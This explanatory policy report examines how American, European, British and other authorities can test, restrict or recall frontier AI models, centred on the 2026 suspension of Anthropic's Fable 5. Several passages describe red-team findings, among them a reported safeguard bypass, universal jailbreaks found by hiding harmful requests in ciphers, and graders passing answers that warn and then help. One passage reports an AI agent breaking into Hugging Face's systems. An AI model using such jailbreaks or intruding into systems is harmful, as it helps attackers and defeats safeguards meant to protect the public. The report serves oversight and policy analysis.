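Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted under a different authority. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first let only selected organisations use it to find security flaws. In the second week of June, it launched Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic thought narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable and relied on monitoring to catch them.

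An Amazon researcher then found what looked like a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Officials worried that attackers could use the method to reach the model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

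Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this size, no frontier developer could release anything.

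This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government has not published its evidence. But Anthropic's general point about jailbreaks is hard to dismiss. If the red line were that no safeguard may ever fail, every current model would cross it. A usable rule would have to specify how much dangerous help a model may give once someone gets past its safeguards, and how much more that may be than other tools already provide. The letter contained no details of the danger, so Anthropic could not know what it had to fix.

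The department eased its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. These partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Anthropic described the approved organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, although Fable was the version with more safeguards. Access to both models resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

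### Whether a CAISI test played a part

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. The decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

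The immediate trigger was a report from another company, Amazon. Outside researchers often find flaws that official testers miss, and an authority should be able to act on a credible warning from anyone. But Amazon has commercial interests in AI, and a regulator that receives such a warning should have someone independent reproduce the result before it recalls a product used by millions. CAISI was in the same department and had the expertise to do this. The public record does not show that anyone asked it to confirm the jailbreak before the letter went out.

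### Can using a hosted model be an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS can issue them quickly because they need no public notice.

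Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will serve foreign military intelligence. The second provision applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians.

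The order is lawful only if export law controls the model and letting a foreigner use it counts as an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it four months later.

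The second point is harder still for the government. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or code. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

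Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best possible reply, that users can copy a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the responses. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The department could argue that if access allows a rival to rebuild the technology, then access amounts to a release.

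The essay disputes this by comparing a chatbot's answers to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. BIS also decided in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

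The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which a single answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item, such as a weapon. That would come closer to the weapons red line than the actual order did, because it would depend on the content of the model's answers. But the letter did not mention individual answers, and BIS would have trouble requiring a licence for answers that do not exist yet. Sanctions law already reaches some cloud services, but Rozenshtein considers it even weaker support, partly because it protects the exchange of "informational materials".

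Just Security found the tool familiar but its breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. The Harvard Law Review essay went furthest of the three analyses. It called the legal backing "novel and uncertain" and concluded that if access is not a release, the department had no authority over foreigners inside the United States.

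Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Anthropic had its models back eight days later, so the order had its effect without a court first deciding whether it was legal. A developer that receives such a letter has to weigh its chance of winning in court against the penalties if it defies the order and loses. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and companies risk fines and the loss of their export privileges.

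### What export controls cannot reach

Even if the courts accepted the department's theory, export law would be poorly suited to enforcing red lines because it regulates who receives something. The only reason Fable 5 went offline for Americans was that Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that checked every customer's citizenship could have kept serving them. Restricting access by nationality might make sense for keeping a hacking tool away from foreign spies, but it makes little sense for a model that can copy itself, because the danger doesn't depend on the user's nationality.

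A file of open weights is much closer to what export law traditionally controls, and handing it to a foreigner would probably count as a release of technology. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. The department would therefore have to send its letter before the developer uploaded the file. It would need to know by then what the model could do, and would depend on the developer or a voluntary tester to tell it.

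### GPT-5.6 and the claim of a licensing system

OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, on 26 June, the day the department eased its order on Mythos. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and told users that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly.

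The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now runs a licensing system in practice. In its view, a secret framework, the action against Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to one, though no single step does. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the president. Its analyst Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the Lawfare article with the same thesis, so neither independently confirms the other.

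The administration's denial is correct about the text of the executive order. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule and faces no penalty under it. There is also no list of models that must wait and no required form. China's filing system, by comparison, has an official procedure, a public list of approved services and a well-known consequence for operating without approval.

In practice, though, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 just as it would have under a licence. It held back a finished product for 12 days and launched it broadly only after the government agreed. It decided to do this two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI described the limited launch as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", which suggests that it expected to go through something similar again.

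The evidence therefore supports the claim for the two most prominent American releases of that summer, but it does not show that every frontier model since then has needed permission. The administration could settle the question by publishing the framework, and its refusal to do so strengthens the critics' case. "Licensing system" may even be too generous a name, because such a system would have criteria that a developer could meet and a way to appeal, while the June decisions depended on who had influence with the president.

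That also makes the power easy to misuse. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company would not let the military use its technology for every lawful purpose. Just Security said it was unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic's models, and some observers suspected retaliation. The department could use the same secret procedure to stop a dangerous model or to punish an unpopular company, and outsiders could not tell which it had done. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

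### The September accord and the state laws

The administration's next step was again voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

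The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

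Outside auditors with good access could be a real improvement, because they might see models that a company uses only internally. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the dated commitments requires a company to hold back a model that fails an audit. The auditors will therefore produce test reports, in the sense of the first section, and no authority is assigned to act on them.

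Three states have laws that place some binding requirements on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This provision comes closest to enforcing a red line, but the company decides where the line is. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, and counts the New York and Illinois laws among those that imitate it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three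 laws appears to let a state block a release or order a model withdrawn.

### The four questions for CAISI and the Commerce Department

CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but the department's power to block comes from export law, which CAISI does not administer.

| Question | CAISI | Commerce Department, through export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access to a model? | No. Developers share closed models voluntarily; anyone can download open weights | No general power to demand a model for testing, though it could presumably ask for tests before granting a licence |
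| Does it act before release? | Often, if the developer agrees | It can, but in June 2026 it acted days after Fable 5 launched |
| Can it forbid or reverse a release? | No | It has done so for hosted models, on a disputed legal basis and formally only for foreign users. It cannot recall published weights |
| What is the penalty for disobedience? | None | Fines, loss of export privileges and, for wilful violations, prison |

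CAISI is therefore an advisory body. The department is the obvious authority to act on its advice, but no rule requires it to wait for a CAISI test, follow the result or explain why it has not. If CAISI found that an American model could copy itself to a rented server, Lutnick could immediately send the developer a letter. He could also do nothing, and because CAISI's reports on American models are no longer published, the public might never learn of the finding.

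Congress has considered strengthening CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would write CAISI into law, raise its budget to $20 million and commission a study of whether it needs more authority. Representative Obernolte's more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the organisations that audit frontier developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

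## The European Union, Britain and the other institutes: who can order a withdrawal

The EU AI Office is unusual among the bodies that test frontier models because it is part of a regulator with express legal powers over them. That regulator, the European Commission, can examine a general-purpose model, have it withdrawn and fine its developer. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and so far appears to have used only the mildest, the power to ask questions. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal powers, but leading developers let it test models before launch.

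### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". Article 55 requires them to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Examples of these risks in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves. The weapons and replication red lines are therefore both recognisable in the Act, but as risks for developers to manage, and the Act does not prohibit models with these capabilities.

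A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Engineers usually estimate the total as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time:

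6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold, so the presumption would not cover one of the best-known open-weight models of 2025. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can also change the threshold.

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition, or once they know that it will. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold because they reserve computing power well in advance. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before the public does.

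But the notice only informs the Commission, which cannot refuse it the way the CAC can refuse a filing. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply, but the launch can still go ahead.

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so Chinese and American developers are under the same rules as French ones. The rules do not seem to cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory abroad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that models with systemic risk must meet the notification and safety duties even if they are open-source.

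### From a question to a recall

The Commission's first power, under Article 91, is to ask for the technical documentation that the Act makes providers keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply.

The AI Office can then examine the model itself under Article 92, either because the documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

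*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access testers get. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see which tests the Commission runs. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Testers could presumably use this rule to demand a version without safeguards. Neither China's Interim Measures nor CAISI's agreements give a public tester such a clear right to the weights.

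Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to get back or disable what customers already have. The Commission needs an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask for risk reduction. The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate, but a court would probably still expect strong evidence for the harsher measure.

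Under Article 101, a provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

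The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings. These can include a ban on placing the model on the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest EU law comes to stopping a release in advance, but each order applies to one provider, and other releases do not have to wait for a decision.

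A developer could challenge the legal basis of such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Interim measures do not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or 101, so a court would have to decide whether a ban on release is a procedural detail or a new power that only the legislators could grant.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

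The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules. The omnibus postponed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that it did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The powers described above took effect on schedule.

The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, gives the AI Office more authority over the products built on these models. If one company makes both a model and a system that runs on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office now supervises the system too, with some exceptions for regulated products and sensitive public uses. It can inspect and seal business premises in the EU, have a system withdrawn, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income until the company obeys. For models, Article 101 provides only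 for fines, so the AI Office may find it easier to put continuous pressure on a chatbot's operator than on someone who publishes weights. But most of the duties for AI systems concern how people use them, so a dangerous capability alone may not breach any duty.

According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the enforcement powers apply only from August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, is one of these models.

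### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Until then, Mätzler had seen a very cooperative style of supervision.

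The Commission's questions followed an incident in July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside testers and how they monitor a model after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already talking to them. The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that these companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

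The European Commission announced that it would start with technical compliance dialogues, its "first tool of choice", and use formal powers where talking is not enough. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after that.

On 11 September, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety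 practices. It also reports that three advocacy groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders that month to use every stage of enforcement, from evaluations to removal from the market. No compulsory evaluation, withdrawal or fine for a general-purpose model appears to have followed by early December.

Four months is short by the standards of EU enforcement. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after its Digital Services Act powers began, but none led to a fine in the first year. Staffing may be a tighter constraint than time. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Most of the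 safety staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but a thorough test of one frontier model could occupy many of them for weeks.

### What a signatory of the Code of Practice hands over

The Act's duties are general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice in 2025 to make them specific. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. Signing does not legally prove compliance, because the Act grants no presumption of conformity to those who follow a code.

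The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes a framework that defines levels of risk and specifies in advance which are acceptable. The company must give the AI Office this framework within five business days of adopting it.

The developer must also send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer describes the model and its safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states the conditions under which the risk would no longer be acceptable. The report includes the results of the developer's evaluations, with samples of the model's answers, and any reports from outside testers. A developer acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim version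 and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

The AI Office could use the report to compare the company's reasons for launching with the raw results and ask about any discrepancies. But it may have only hours to read the report before the public gets the model, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. As in California, the company sets its own risk threshold. The Commission can dispute that threshold, but the Code contains no common numerical limit on weapons uplift.

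### A dangerous model one week after launch

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code launches a hosted model in the EU. A week later, university biologists discover that the model guides novices through steps in making a pathogen that novices could not complete with a search engine and textbooks. The law sets the 21-day minimum below, but the other timings are illustrative.

| When | What happens | Who decides |
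|---|---|---|
| Months before launch | The developer notifies the Commission that training will cross the threshold | The developer has to notify; the Commission cannot refuse |
| Day 0 | The developer launches the model and submits its Model Report | The developer |
| Day 7 | The biologists send their results to the AI Office | The biologists |
| Days 8 to 10 | The AI Office questions the developer, which may take the model offline itself | The developer |
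| From day 10, if urgent | The Commission orders the model off the market as an interim measure | The Commission, if it finds a prima facie breach |
| From day 10, otherwise | The AI Office consults the AI Board and starts an evaluation; the Commission demands access by a set date | The AI Office and the Commission |
| Some weeks later | The Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission |
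| If the developer refuses | The Commission sends preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply and may then fine the developer | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |

The urgent option depends on what the developer did before launch. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce risks, but not to guarantee that the model is harmless. If the developer skipped its biological tests, the Commission would have the prima facie breach it needs. If it tested carefully and missed the problem, its lawyers could argue that it had complied with the Act, and the Commission might have to evaluate the model first while people kept using it. The Commission would have a better case if the developer did nothing after seeing the biologists' results, because the duty to reduce risks continues after launch.

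A cooperative developer could settle the matter by day 10. The Act encourages this by allowing the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" before any request and the Commission to make the company's promises binding. This procedure is slower than the US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, but it gives the company a better chance to correct a mistaken accusation.

If the developer published the weights on day 0, the Commission could still require it to take down the files. But the Act's fines for model providers would not apply to someone who only kept a copy on a private computer.

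### Britain's institute: agreements in place of powers

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it powers over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a launch or fine anyone. It gets access by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding with the British government in February and July 2025 respectively, neither of them legally binding.

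The British institute has nonetheless done substantial work. In late 2024 it published the results of pre-release tests it had run with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and built a benchmark for self-replication.

Some tests led developers to change their products. When UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. Anthropic let the British and American institutes attack early versions of the filters that guard its models against weapons questions. The testers got past them by hiding harmful requests in ciphers, among other tricks. After one serious universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the filters' structure, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones open. These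 accounts come from the two companies, which had a reason to present the cooperation favourably, but both admitted to flaws that outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

In December 2025 UK AISI reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined, but that biological safeguards had become much harder to break. An expert needed about ten minutes to break them in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Seven hours of work would deter a casual user, but not a group that wants a weapon.

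UK AISI's findings seem to have improved safeguards, but no developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of them. If the institute found that a model could copy itself to a rented server, it could warn the company and the minister, who has no specific power to forbid the release.

The Labour Party promised such a power in outline. Its 2024 election manifesto announced binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. More than two years later, Britain appears to have no such law. The closest substitute is probably the Online Safety Act 2023, under which the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to restrict access to a service. The Act covers illegal content and harm to children, so it would be of little use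 against a model with dangerous capabilities.

### Is voluntary access better?

The case for the British arrangement is that developers tell more to a tester who cannot punish them. A company that could be fined has reason to have lawyers check every answer, and it might avoid looking for flaws it would have to disclose. Anthropic gave outside attackers unfinished filters, which it might not have shown to a regulator building a case against it. Agreements are also fast, because nobody has to state a legal basis or set a deadline.

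The EU's experience before August 2026 supports part of this argument. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the Commission wanted access to models with strong hacking abilities but could not yet compel it. OpenAI approached the Commission with an offer, while talks with Anthropic proved harder, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access. By June, UK AISI was helping test the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch. Britain became involved earlier through trust and technical skill than the EU did through the prospect of legal powers.

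The same episode also shows the limits of goodwill when a company hesitates. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect. Britain has no such fallback, so a developer could end its agreement after an embarrassing result, offer a weaker version of the model, or give the testers three days instead of three weeks.

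Another government could also cut off testers' access. The US export order against Anthropic applied to every foreign national, which on its wording included British civil servants, so a close ally's testers could have lost access to the models Washington considered most dangerous. Such an order could also limit the EU's powers, because a fine cannot make a company break American law. The company would then have to choose between the American and European markets.

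The voluntary approach has the better record so far at finding and fixing flaws, partly because it started almost three years earlier. Enforcing a red line is harder for it, because the developer who matters most is the one who has seen a bad result and still wants to launch. That developer's earlier candour does not help if nobody can block the launch. The two approaches could be combined by having one body test informally and a separate regulator compel access when cooperation fails. The Commission is trying to do both from one office by preferring dialogue before formal requests. Developers may still speak less freely to it, because the officials they talk to can later help to fine them.

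### Six other countries

South Korea comes closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach, enter premises and order the company to end the breach. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A frontier developer could easily pay that, so the ministry has to rely on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

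Japan chose not to include penalties in its AI Promotion Act of 2025. The act asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can study incidents and give advice. The four answers in the table cover laws on AI models, not general laws on privacy, crime or consumer protection.

| Country | Can anyone compel access? | Does anyone act before release? | Can anyone forbid or reverse a release? | Penalty | Legal source |
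|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches | Developers have duties, but need no approval | The ministry can order a breach stopped; there is no express recall power | Up to 30 million won | AI Basic Act |
| Japan | No; companies have a duty to cooperate but face no sanction | Only by agreement | No, the government can only advise | None | AI Promotion Act |
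| Singapore | No | Only by agreement | No | None | No binding law on frontier models; voluntary frameworks |
| Canada | No | Only by agreement | No | None | None; a bill on AI lapsed in January 2025 |
| France | The European Commission can | The Commission receives notice, but gives no approval | The Commission can | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU AI Act |
| Australia | No | Only by agreement | No | None | None specific to frontier models |

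France has its own institute, INESIA, but cannot use it to enforce the AI Act against a model provider, because the European Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. If French testers found a dangerous capability in a model from Mistral, which is based in Paris, they would have to send the evidence to the Commission.

General laws have sometimes been enough to take a chatbot offline. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after that country's privacy commission raised concerns. Both authorities acted within weeks of the app becoming popular, but their concern was personal data, and neither measure affected the published weights. A privacy regulator would have no obvious grounds for acting against a model that copies itself without processing personal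 data.

### Institutes inside and outside the regulator

The EU AI Office is the only one of these institutes that is part of the authority with power over models. Its testers can pass a result to officials in the same institution who draft withdrawal requests.

South Korea separates testing from enforcement. Its institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research organisation, while the science ministry holds the legal powers. The ministry oversees ETRI, so the institute has an obvious place to report a bad result, but it cannot issue orders itself. France has a looser version of this separation, since its testers work for national bodies and the regulator is in another country.

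The remaining institutes are not backed by an AI regulator. Britain, Canada and Australia put theirs in government departments that both promote the technology industry and manage its risks. Japan's is in a public agency for information technology, and Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University. A department can give an institute money, security clearances and a minister's attention, but not powers that Parliament has not granted. If the Canadian institute found that a model gave novices serious help with a pathogen, its best chance of getting the model withdrawn might be to persuade the developer or send the evidence to the European Union.

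## Do different institutes get the same result from the same test?

A country that accepts another's test result assumes that its own testers would have found much the same thing. The Network has been checking this assumption since 2024 by having several institutes test the same models. After the institutes compared their code, their scores on a simple benchmark came within two points of each other. When they wrote their own prompts or used an AI model for grading, their scores differed by about ten points. No Chinese institute has taken part in these exercises, and Chinese and Western tests of self-replication measure such different things that their results are hard to compare.

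### One model, three institutes

The Network ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024, just before its opening meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to compare their methods rather than to learn anything new about the model. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for scoring models). GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, so a model that invents answers loses points. The American institute ran the third, MMMLU, in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for the model.

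On GSM8K, the first scores differed by more than five points, although all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. After sharing their code and logs, the institutes found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on the text's length. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. A regulator who had seen only Singapore's first score would have underestimated the model by about six points and could not have told from the score that anything was wrong.

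The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, and it did not come from a mistake.

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Instructions | Step-by-step reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic | No | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | Basic | No | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Detailed | Yes | 82.7 |

The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, while their reported margins of error are only 0.4 and 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The American testers had spent extra time improving their prompt for this benchmark. Both scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what a user would get from a plain request, and the American one is closer to what the model can do when somebody makes an effort. The American score matters more for a red line on capability, because people who want a dangerous answer will also make an effort. A rule with a numerical threshold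 would therefore have to specify how much effort the testers should make.

### What an automatic grader missed

The Network presented the results of its next exercise, a multilingual test, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third AI model graded the answers, then people at the participating institutes graded them again. On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

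The automatic grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then helped with the harmful request. The automatic grader often passed these answers because of the warning, while the human graders judged them on the help they gave.

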